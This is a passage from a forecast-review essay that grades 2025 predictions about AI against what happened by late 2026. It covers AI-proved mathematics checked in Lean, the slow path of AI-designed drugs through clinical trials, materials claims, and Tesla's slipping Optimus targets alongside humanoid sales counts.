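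AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026. That gives Todd's forecast a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible, and he calls the forecast "woefully off". He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to have new ideas. Formal validation of the proof could take several years, so a forecast that required the Clay Institute to pay the prize would still be open.

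Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Altman was also fairly close. In October 2025, he said in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* that GPT-5 was showing a "glimmer" of new science in "very tiny things", and that there was a chance GPT-6 could "really do it".

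### From Erdős problems to ten results in August

The first tests of these forecasts were problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of them, some deep and some merely neglected. The tests began in October 2025, when OpenAI's vice president for science announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, the model had only found solutions already on the internet (Olson, 2025, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*).

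Results at the time were modest. A November 2025 paper described mathematicians' tests of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. The system slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). One of the mathematicians thought an expert might have obtained any single result with a few months' work.

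In February 2026 OpenAI tested a model still in training on ten research problems from First Proof, a public challenge, and estimated that the model solved at least five. In May an agent that checked its proofs by computer solved nine open Erdős problems, according to The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026). Another OpenAI model solved a problem that Erdős had posed eight decades earlier and offered $500 to solve. The Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called the result a "spectacular solution", according to The Washington Post.

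Around the start of August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems whose main questions had gone at least a decade without progress. OpenAI said finding them cost roughly $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026) took this as the cost of each solution and noted that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve.

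### How a computer checks a proof

Each of the August results came with a certificate in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. The certificate contains the statement and its proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules.

Suppose the statement is that the sum of two even numbers is even. If the numbers are 2m and 2n, the proof has to supply a whole number that, when doubled, gives their sum. It supplies m + n, and the kernel confirms that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). If the proof had supplied m − n, the check would have failed. The kernel catches sign errors like this, which can go unnoticed for months in a 100-page manuscript. It applies the same check whether the proof came from a professor or from a language model prone to making things up.

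noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that the kernel doesn't cover. A file can assume extra axioms, it can use shortcuts such as a placeholder that leaves a step unproved, or its formal statement can differ from the problem in the title. A short command exposes extra axioms, but only people can judge whether the statement is the right one. A theorem about all numbers that are both above and below zero, for example, is true and easy to prove because there are no such numbers.

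This makes it practical to trust very long proofs, because a mathematician only has to read the statement and its definitions, which may take up a page, and the computer checks the rest.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. The Millennium Prize problem is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can form a singularity, a point where its speed becomes infinite within a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, gives a proof that a singularity can form. Real fluids consist of molecules, so the result has no immediate practical use.

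About 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They exchanged almost five million messages, and the computing cost several million dollars. If every agent ran throughout, their combined running time was about 100 years (10,000 × 88 hours). Another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean.

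OpenAI's agents built on an idea from the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 the two had found singularities in a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, each driven by a smooth outside force. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the combined force in their work was not smooth. The agents found a way to keep the combined force smooth.

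Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had already done the same for the Euler equations with help from several AI models. OpenAI admits that rumours of their progress inspired its attempt. Buckmaster alleged that the company had also learned of their method and used it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied this, saying "We did not use their prompt or proofs to prompt our models", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The dispute affects who deserves credit and perhaps how independently the agents worked. But even by Buckmaster's account, AI took the last and hardest step to the full problem.

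### Results on 372 problems at once

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 open problems. OpenAI counted 63% of these problems (about 234) as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have real part 1/2. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the real parts of these zeros lay between 0 and 1 but had never ruled out zeros in any strip of fixed width within that range. OpenAI's model proved that no real part is above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mismatch with the intended claim.

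Another paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard to solve even approximately. One such problem is dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum number of such links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is as hard as solving a whole class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

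A third result concerned equations built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication. The model proved that no general procedure can decide whether such an equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure can do this for whole-number solutions. The model's proof relies on two other new papers in the release, so an error in either could invalidate it.

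#### Failures and withdrawals

This time OpenAI disclosed that its model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). So OpenAI published nothing from about 91% of the attempts, and only about 6% led to a full solution.

Even with that failure rate, the results were cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that an average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly value at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts took the same amount, the total per result, including failures, was about 32 hours (3 × 4,000/372), or $1,000 to $11,000. The zeta function result didn't come from the standard procedure and probably cost far more.

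OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in research mathematics. Only 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate by then, so more errors may be found in the rest.

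When the proofs appeared, people had understood almost none of them. In *The Mathocalypse*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quotes his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help and described its central device as "a completely new bizarre code".

Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. One speeds up the Fourier transform, a calculation used throughout signal processing, by reducing a factor of log n to (log n)^0.9999999999999. Ignoring other overhead, that saves about one step in three trillion on a billion data points. But he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find uses for some of them.

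### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Later in October, AI overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many computer scientists had relied on for years. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem that gives a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With n unknowns there are 2^n possible choices. The hypothesis said that the time any method needs in the worst case grows exponentially, to at least 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero.

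OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in work released on 26 October, with a proof checked in Lean. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and said an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both showed that the exponent can grow more slowly than n, the number of unknowns. If it grew like the square root of n, for example, going from 100 unknowns to 400 would raise it from 10 to 20 rather than from 100 to 400. Such a method would still be too slow to settle the Millennium problem of whether P equals NP, which depends on whether 3-SAT can be solved in time that grows only like a fixed power of n.

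The refutation removed the support for many results showing that particular problems are hard, because those results assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version that the refutation also disproves. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so people can evidently learn from some AI proofs quickly.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

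In early November a start-up called Physical Superintelligence proved a conjecture of Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. The conjecture concerns how many times a computer must read from a long string of random data to answer a yes-or-no question about it. It implies that if a quantum computer can answer with few reads, an ordinary computer can answer correctly on most strings with only moderately more. A quantum computer can therefore use exponentially fewer reads only when the data has some special structure, as in the problem of factoring large numbers.

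The company's research system, running on a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through and understood it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and is also a Millennium problem. An unreleased Claude model tried and failed to prove it over the summer, but raised the known minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's October result ruled out zeros far from the line. On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the whole hypothesis.

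The gain in precision is large. Below 10^24 there are about 1.8 × 10^22 primes. The October result limits the error in the standard estimate to roughly x^(7/8), or 10^21, which is about 5% of the total. The full hypothesis reduces it to roughly x^(1/2), or 10^12. (Both figures ignore smaller factors.)

*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, but no paper explaining the proof. The next day, two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical library wrote that they had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

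The proof was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge started the search in an easier setting, then steered it towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof would clearly satisfy LEAP's question, which allowed for substantial help. A forecaster who had asked about AI working alone might reject it, but would find it harder to reject the Navier–Stokes result.

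### Why checkable answers beat the forecasts

Proof checking helps in training, just as automatic tests do for code. It also makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Suppose a model has one chance in 1,000 of proving a theorem on any attempt. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.999^n

or 63% after 1,000 attempts and 99% after 5,000. Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proof among thousands of plausible wrong ones. In practice attempts by one model aren't independent, since an idea that the model can't think of will be missing from all of them. Running many agents that share what they learn, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes, may partly solve that.

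Models also improved when developers let them work longer. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that extending an earlier model's thinking from minutes to hours had brought surprising gains. They warned that the tasks that matter for more general AI will be vaguer and harder to judge.

Forecasters may also have pictured AI working on one famous problem at a time, as a mathematician would. But a company can give a model 4,000 problems and publish whatever it solves. This made AI much more likely to solve at least one famous problem, even though each attempt would probably fail.

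These advantages apply much less to work that no program can score, so the rapid progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI will soon run a laboratory or an office as well as it does mathematics.

### Altman's forecasts for 2026

On capability alone, Altman's forecast for 2026 came true. The table also grades the versions that he and OpenAI gave later.

| Forecast | Date given | Result by early December 2026 |
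|---|---|---|
| AIs "discovering new stuff" in 2026, and maybe making or helping with "some very large scientific discoveries" | May 2025 | Correct, if mathematics counts as science |
| Systems that can "figure out novel insights" in 2026 | June 2025 | Correct |
| A chance that GPT-6 can "really do" new science | October 2025 | Correct for mathematics, since an early version solved the ten problems released in August |
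| "Very small discoveries" in 2026, and more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | November 2025 | Much too cautious |

OpenAI's most recent forecast was its most cautious and least accurate. Altman's "off the top of my head" answer in May 2025 was more accurate than the forecast his company published six months later.

Altman didn't exclude mathematics from his forecast, and these results would be very large discoveries in any field where they were possible. A strict grader could still say that "scientific discoveries" should tell people something about the physical world, and mathematics is not an experimental science. That reading makes some sense because Altman based the forecast on the idea that scientific knowledge drives economic growth.

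"Novel insights" is also hard to grade, because a correct proof that nobody understands may not give anyone an insight. The Riemann proof is the clearest example, since in late November it existed only as code and a short note. Experts have understood the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, so it is a safer basis for the grade. Even some proofs that people had barely begun to read contained new ideas, such as the code that surprised Moshkovitz.

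## Medicines, materials and other paths from discovery to economic value

Altman expected discoveries to lead to economic growth, but the mathematical results of 2026 had few practical uses by that December. AI-driven discovery had added some economic value by then, mainly by making software more efficient. In medicine, where forecasters expected some of the largest benefits, one AI-designed drug had done well in a small trial, but no such drug had full approval in the United States.

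### What people forecast for medicine

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that grew out of DeepMind's work on predicting protein shapes. In 2025 he said Isomorphic would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding, but its results were still preclinical and Hassabis spoke of driving its first programmes "towards clinical trials". Isomorphic will probably miss the second date too, although it could still dose a first patient before the new year.

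Weak software doesn't seem to be the reason. In February, Isomorphic Labs reported that its design system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's best-known protein model, on a hard test of predicting how molecules fit proteins. Investors have also put $7.7 billion into the company, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). That money reflects what investors hope the drugs will be worth and is not itself economic value.

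In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei made a much bolder forecast. He expected AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. That period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026, so the forecast can't be proved wrong before 2036. He reasoned that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. One of his examples is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system known since the 1980s, which scientists took another 25 years to turn into a general gene-editing tool.

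The LEAP forecast is easier to grade. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked what share of US sales of recently approved drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. The median expert said 1.6% in 2027, 5% in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters said 45% for 2040, and this was one of the few questions on which they were clearly more optimistic than the experts. One panellist started by estimating that AI had discovered 9% of the drugs then entering trials. Since trials and approval take about ten years, AI's share of approvals should be slightly above 9% a decade later. Its share of sales could be very different, because one very successful drug can outsell dozens of others.

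Experts also doubt that new drugs would quickly save many lives. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reported median forecasts that tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would kill 1.65 million people in 2050 with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. But many panellists didn't expect AI-discovered treatments to matter much in the near term, because poverty and poor health systems keep these deaths high. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expected American life expectancy to rise only from 79 to 95 by 2100, which is hard to reconcile with predictions of a century of medical progress in a decade.

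### From molecule to sale

A drug project usually starts with a target, such as a protein that contributes to a disease. Researchers then look for a molecule that acts on it. Getting from target to candidate drug typically takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. After safety tests in the laboratory and in animals, the company tests the candidate in people. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* gives these figures from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

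| Phase | People | Main question | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | Does it work better than the alternative? | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

Multiplying the shares gives a 6% to 7% chance of getting through all three phases. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* gives a similar chance of approval, 6.7%, based on 10,954 development programmes between 2014 and 2023. However, the drugs fail at different points. Phase 1 success has fallen below 40%, because companies now look for early signs that a drug works and drop weak candidates sooner. Phase 2 success is 28%. If phase 1 success were 40%, an overall rate of 6.7% would require about 60% of the drugs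 that enter phase 3 to reach the market, roughly twice the FDA's figure for that phase.

The trials themselves take perhaps two to seven years, but clinical development as a whole took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Companies spend much of the remaining time planning the next trial and raising money for it. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that the gaps between trials had grown by three months.

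#### A drug designed in 2026

Suppose a company finishes designing a drug at the end of 2026. If safety tests take one year and clinical development, including the regulator's review, takes ten, the drug goes on sale at the end of 2037. The company might earn money sooner by licensing the drug to a larger firm. Fortune (2025) reports that Isomorphic plans to do this after early trials. But a licence fee only moves money between companies, and patients don't benefit until the drug works and doctors can prescribe it.

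The next table starts a new project at the end of 2026 instead, and changes how long the design stage takes.

| Design stage | Trials begin | First sale | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years, as usual | End of 2031 | End of 2041 | 15 years |
| 18 months, with AI | Mid-2029 | Mid-2039 | 12.5 years |
| No time at all | End of 2027 | End of 2037 | 11 years |
| No time at all, and clinical development takes one year | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | 2 years |

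Cutting only the design stage to 18 months saves 17% of the total, and even instant design saves only 27%. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on much faster trials, and he thinks about a year per drug is possible. He argues that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect their effects. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect, a trial needs about

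n = 16 × (σ/δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the drug's average effect and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. If the effect is a fifth of a standard deviation, each group needs 400 patients. If it is four times as large, each group needs only 25.

Safety testing is harder to speed up. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 12% for 25 patients. A very effective cancer drug might be worth that risk, but a new pill for mild high blood pressure wouldn't be. Finding a side effect that takes two years to appear also means following patients for at least two years, however capable the drug's designer is.

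#### Would AI-designed drugs fail less often?

Even if AI saved no time in drug development, it could add a lot of value by helping more drugs succeed. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that AI-enabled programmes at small companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, well above that of comparable programmes without AI. The two groups had about the same success rate in phase 2. If a company raised its phase 1 success rate from 50% to 75% and nothing else changed, its chance of getting each drug to market would rise from 6.7% to about 10%.

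This evidence is encouraging, but the sample is small, and too few of the drugs have finished phase 3 to compare results there. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that researchers already knew, and such drugs may be more likely to succeed however a company designs them. A 2024 analysis by Boston Consulting Group found a similar pattern, with phase 1 success of 80% to 90% but ordinary results in phase 2, according to IntuitionLabs. AI seems to be better at making safe, predictable molecules than at choosing which biological process to target.

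### The most advanced drugs

Rentosertib, from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, has the strongest claim to be an AI-designed drug in late trials. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and often kills. Insilico used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. Going from the target to a drug candidate took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*.

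The phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients in China to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks (*A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*). The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg a day and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group (*The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*). The difference of about 119 mL would matter to patients, since doctors consider a change of roughly 80 mL noticeable.

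However, each group had only about 18 patients. The trial's paper in *Nature Medicine* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Combining them gives an interval of roughly −11 to 248 mL for the difference between the groups, so the true effect could be zero or twice the observed difference. The trial also lasted only 12 weeks, which is short for a disease that progresses over years.

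In September 2026 Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that a patient had received the first dose in a phase 3 trial. If that trial takes the usual one to four years, it will end between late 2027 and late 2030.

Takeda's zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is closer to the market but less clearly AI-designed. It beat an approved rival in a phase 3 trial in June 2026, and AIAIAI.FYI expects an FDA decision in early 2027. But according to IntuitionLabs, its design began around 2016 with physics-based simulations combined with some machine learning, and it acts on a target researchers had already validated.

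IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) reports that no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval by October 2026. Some candidates have failed. In August 2025, the software and drug company Schrödinger stopped developing one after two patients died from the treatment.

The accuracy of LEAP's forecast for 2027 may depend on how its graders treat zasocitinib. If the FDA approves the drug and they count it, AI's share of new drug sales could easily exceed 1.6%, because psoriasis is a large market. If they don't count it, the share will probably be zero. The panel's definition requires significant use of AI in work that probably would not have happened without capabilities developed after 2022. A strict reading would exclude even rentosertib, because Insilico chose its molecule in 2021.

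#### Proteins from a general-purpose model

Chemists may soon rely less on specialised software. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests.

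A success rate of 11% is useful because a laboratory can test many proteins at once. If the designs succeed or fail independently, testing 20 of them gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.89^20). Easy checking helped in mathematics in the same way. But binding is only an early requirement. A medicine must also reach the right part of the body, stay there long enough and do no serious harm, and a laboratory can't check all of that quickly.

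### Materials

In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented GNoME, a model that predicts whether a crystal would be stable by estimating its energy. The team checked promising candidates with slower physics calculations and added the results to the model's training data. They found 2.2 million new structures, of which about 380,000 looked most stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the structures.

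Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials scientists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the listed compounds differed only slightly from known ones, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that no manufacturer would want. Calculating that a crystal is stable doesn't show that anyone can make it cheaply or that it has a valuable use. The list may still help people find candidate materials for better batteries and other uses, but they have to make and test them.

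A related claim about making new materials fared worse. Researchers at a robotic laboratory in Berkeley reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, guided by computer predictions. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. They argued that in many cases the robot had made a known compound whose atoms were arranged less neatly than predicted.

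For a few months, economists took *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) as direct evidence that AI had helped a company invent things. In the paper, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a randomised rollout of an AI tool to 1,018 scientists at a large materials company. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised the paper.

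In May 2025, MIT announced that it had "no confidence" in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It didn't explain exactly what was wrong, citing student privacy. Forecasts that relied on the paper lost their best evidence that AI speeds up every step from a laboratory discovery to a product. AI may still speed up these steps, but nobody has measured the effect well.

### Discoveries that pay at once

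A company can start using a better algorithm as soon as it passes testing. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve writes many versions of a program, scores them automatically and improves the best ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources, and Google had already been using it for more than a year. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%.

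If Google's computing costs $50 billion a year, recovering 0.7% of it is worth $350 million a year. That is a very good return on a few lines of code, and Google started to benefit more than a year before Altman gave his timetable. But it is a one-time improvement, and the annual savings are only about 0.001% of American output.

### Discoveries that impose costs

Some discoveries force people to spend money to restore security they thought they already had. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld the methods and the names of the algorithms. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both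 companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

Many other organisations may now have to hurry too. In 2024 the White House estimated that replacing vulnerable cryptography in the US government's civilian agencies would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The threat from quantum computers would have required most of that spending anyway, so the discovery's main cost comes from doing the work sooner. Spending the whole $7.1 billion three years earlier would cost about $0.9 billion at 4% interest, plus the cost of any mistakes made in a rush. Private companies would face additional costs.

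GDP is a poor measure of such a discovery's value. Statisticians would count much of the replacement software as investment, which raises GDP, even though its users only regain the security they thought they had. The work is beneficial if criminals or a hostile government would otherwise have found the weaknesses first, but the thefts it prevents won't appear in the national accounts.

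## Humanoid robots, 2021 to 2026

The last forecast in Altman's timetable was that robots would start to create serious economic value in 2027. Many of the boldest forecasts about robots concern humanoids, which have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. People designed factories, homes and tools for human bodies, so humanoids could in principle take over many jobs without anyone rebuilding the workplace.

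### Tesla's targets for Optimus

Elon Musk has repeatedly set dates for Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, since announcing it in August 2021. He promised a prototype for 2022 and said the robot could go on sale as early as 2023, according to Fortune (2022). In April 2024 he expected Optimus to do useful tasks in Tesla's factory by the end of that year, and thought Tesla might sell it to others by the end of 2025. "These are just guesses," he added (Business Insider, 2024). Three months later he moved both dates back, promising useful robots in low production for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies in 2026 (Morris, 2024).

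In June 2024 Musk expected one or two thousand robots to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025. In January 2025 he said Tesla planned to build roughly 10,000 that year and that he was "confident" several thousand would be doing useful things by year-end, according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla* (2026).

In the table, a deadline of "2025" means the end of 2025. For targets Tesla still hasn't met, the slip is the time from the deadline to Musk's current target date, about the end of 2027.

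| Announced | Target | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 | Slip in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Show a working prototype | 2022 | Tesla showed one in September 2022 | 0 |
| August 2021 | Put the robot on sale | 2023 | Musk expects the first outside deliveries in late 2027 | 4 |
| April 2024 | Useful tasks in Tesla's factory | 2024 | Musk expects a useful robot, made at scale, in late 2027 | 3 |
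| April 2024 | Sales to other companies | 2025 | Late 2027 | 2 |
| June 2024 | 1,000 to 2,000 robots working in Tesla's factories | 2025 | Late 2027 at the earliest | 2 |
| July 2024 | Low production for Tesla's own use | 2025 | Several hundred a week by August 2026 | 0.7 |
| July 2024 | High production for other companies | 2026 | Late 2027 at the earliest | 1 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 built, several thousand of them useful | 2025 | Late 2027 for the useful ones | 2 |
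| January 2026 | Start production on the new line | 2026 | Production had begun by October | 0 |

The average delay across all the targets is about 1.6 years, or 2.1 years for the seven that Tesla missed. Six of the delays are calculated on the assumption that Musk is right about late 2027. If that date moves by another year, the overall average rises to 2.3 years. The targets also overlap, since the lack of a useful robot explains most of the misses. The *Tesla Optimus Claim Verification Tracker*, from the market-research vendor New Market Pitch, lists 11 promises about Optimus and counts only the prototype as clearly fulfilled.

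The forecast date for Tesla's first outside sales has slipped almost as fast as time has passed. It was 28 months away in August 2021 and 14 months away in October 2026, so the wait shrank by 14 months in just over five years. At that rate, Tesla would make its first outside sale around the end of 2031. This is probably too pessimistic, because Tesla now has a production line, which it lacked when Musk made most of the earlier forecasts.

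#### The admission and the production line

In January 2026 Musk said of Optimus, "It's not in usage in our factories in a material way." Electrek takes this to mean that no robots were doing useful work. Musk's wording doesn't rule out a few basic tasks, but that isn't much progress, since Tesla had already shown an Optimus sorting battery cells into a box in mid-2024 (heise online, *Tesla's humanoid robot Optimus is not productive*). Electrek's *Elon Musk’s top 5 Tesla predictions for 2025 that didn’t happen* found no evidence that Tesla had built even hundreds of the 10,000 robots in 2025.

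Tesla's output of Optimus robots has since risen from a few dozen in the second quarter of 2026 to several hundred a week in August, with a goal of more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year, according to a report by The Information cited by Tangermann (2026) in *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*. Most of these robots stay at Tesla for testing and data collection. In October, Tesla's quarterly report described the robots from its new line in Fremont, California, as the first of production quality, according to 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. But 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, points out that Tesla disclosed no output, orders or revenue for Optimus.

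Tesla designed the Fremont line to make a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. Musk said in October that reaching this rate would take at least a year (Lambert (2026), *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). To reach it in a year from 400 a week, Tesla would have to double its output every nine weeks. Musk had warned in January that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because almost everything in the robot is new (Fortune (2026)). Optimus has about 10,000 parts, and one missing part can stop the line. If each part had a 99.99% chance of being in stock on a given day, and shortages were independent, Tesla would have every part on only 37% of days (0.9999^10,000).

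At Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December, Musk again said he expected production at scale around the fourth quarter of 2027 and outside deliveries from about the end of that year, according to *特斯拉股东大会划重点* (刘, 2026). The date had not changed since October, but six weeks is too short for that to be significant.

Musk's long-range forecasts for Optimus imply far more production than Tesla has planned. In January 2025 he said the robot could bring in "north of $10 trillion in revenue" (Fortune (2025)), and he has estimated an eventual price of $20,000 to $30,000. If he meant yearly revenue, Tesla would have to sell about 400 million robots a year at the midpoint of that price range, while the Fremont line at full speed would bring in only about $25 billion a year. At the December meeting he forecast that Optimus would eventually make up around 80% of Tesla's revenue, though Modern Robotics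 & A.I. notes that it currently makes up none.

### How many humanoids makers sell

Other companies already sell humanoids, mostly in China, but published counts differ by more than a factor of two. ChinaTechNews (2026) lists three counts for the first half of 2026. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a fourth, from a Chinese industry committee. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which has compiled robot statistics for three decades, first counted humanoids in its figures for 2025.

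| Who counted | Period | Humanoids | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFR | All of 2025 | About 7,000 | Worldwide, full-size machines for commercial and professional use |
| Smart Analytics Global | First half of 2026 | 19,100 | Worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | First half of 2026 | Over 22,000 | Worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | First half of 2026 | Over 30,000 | Chinese makers |
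| China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | First half of 2026 | Over 40,000 | Chinese makers, said to have 97% of the world market |

Counterpoint also reported growth of close to 300% from a year earlier, which implies about 5,500 robots in the first half of 2025. If sales were no lower in the second half, Counterpoint's method would give at least 11,000 for 2025, more than 50% above the IFR's 7,000. So the IFR's figure is lower partly because the definitions differ, as well as because the market grew quickly between 2025 and 2026.

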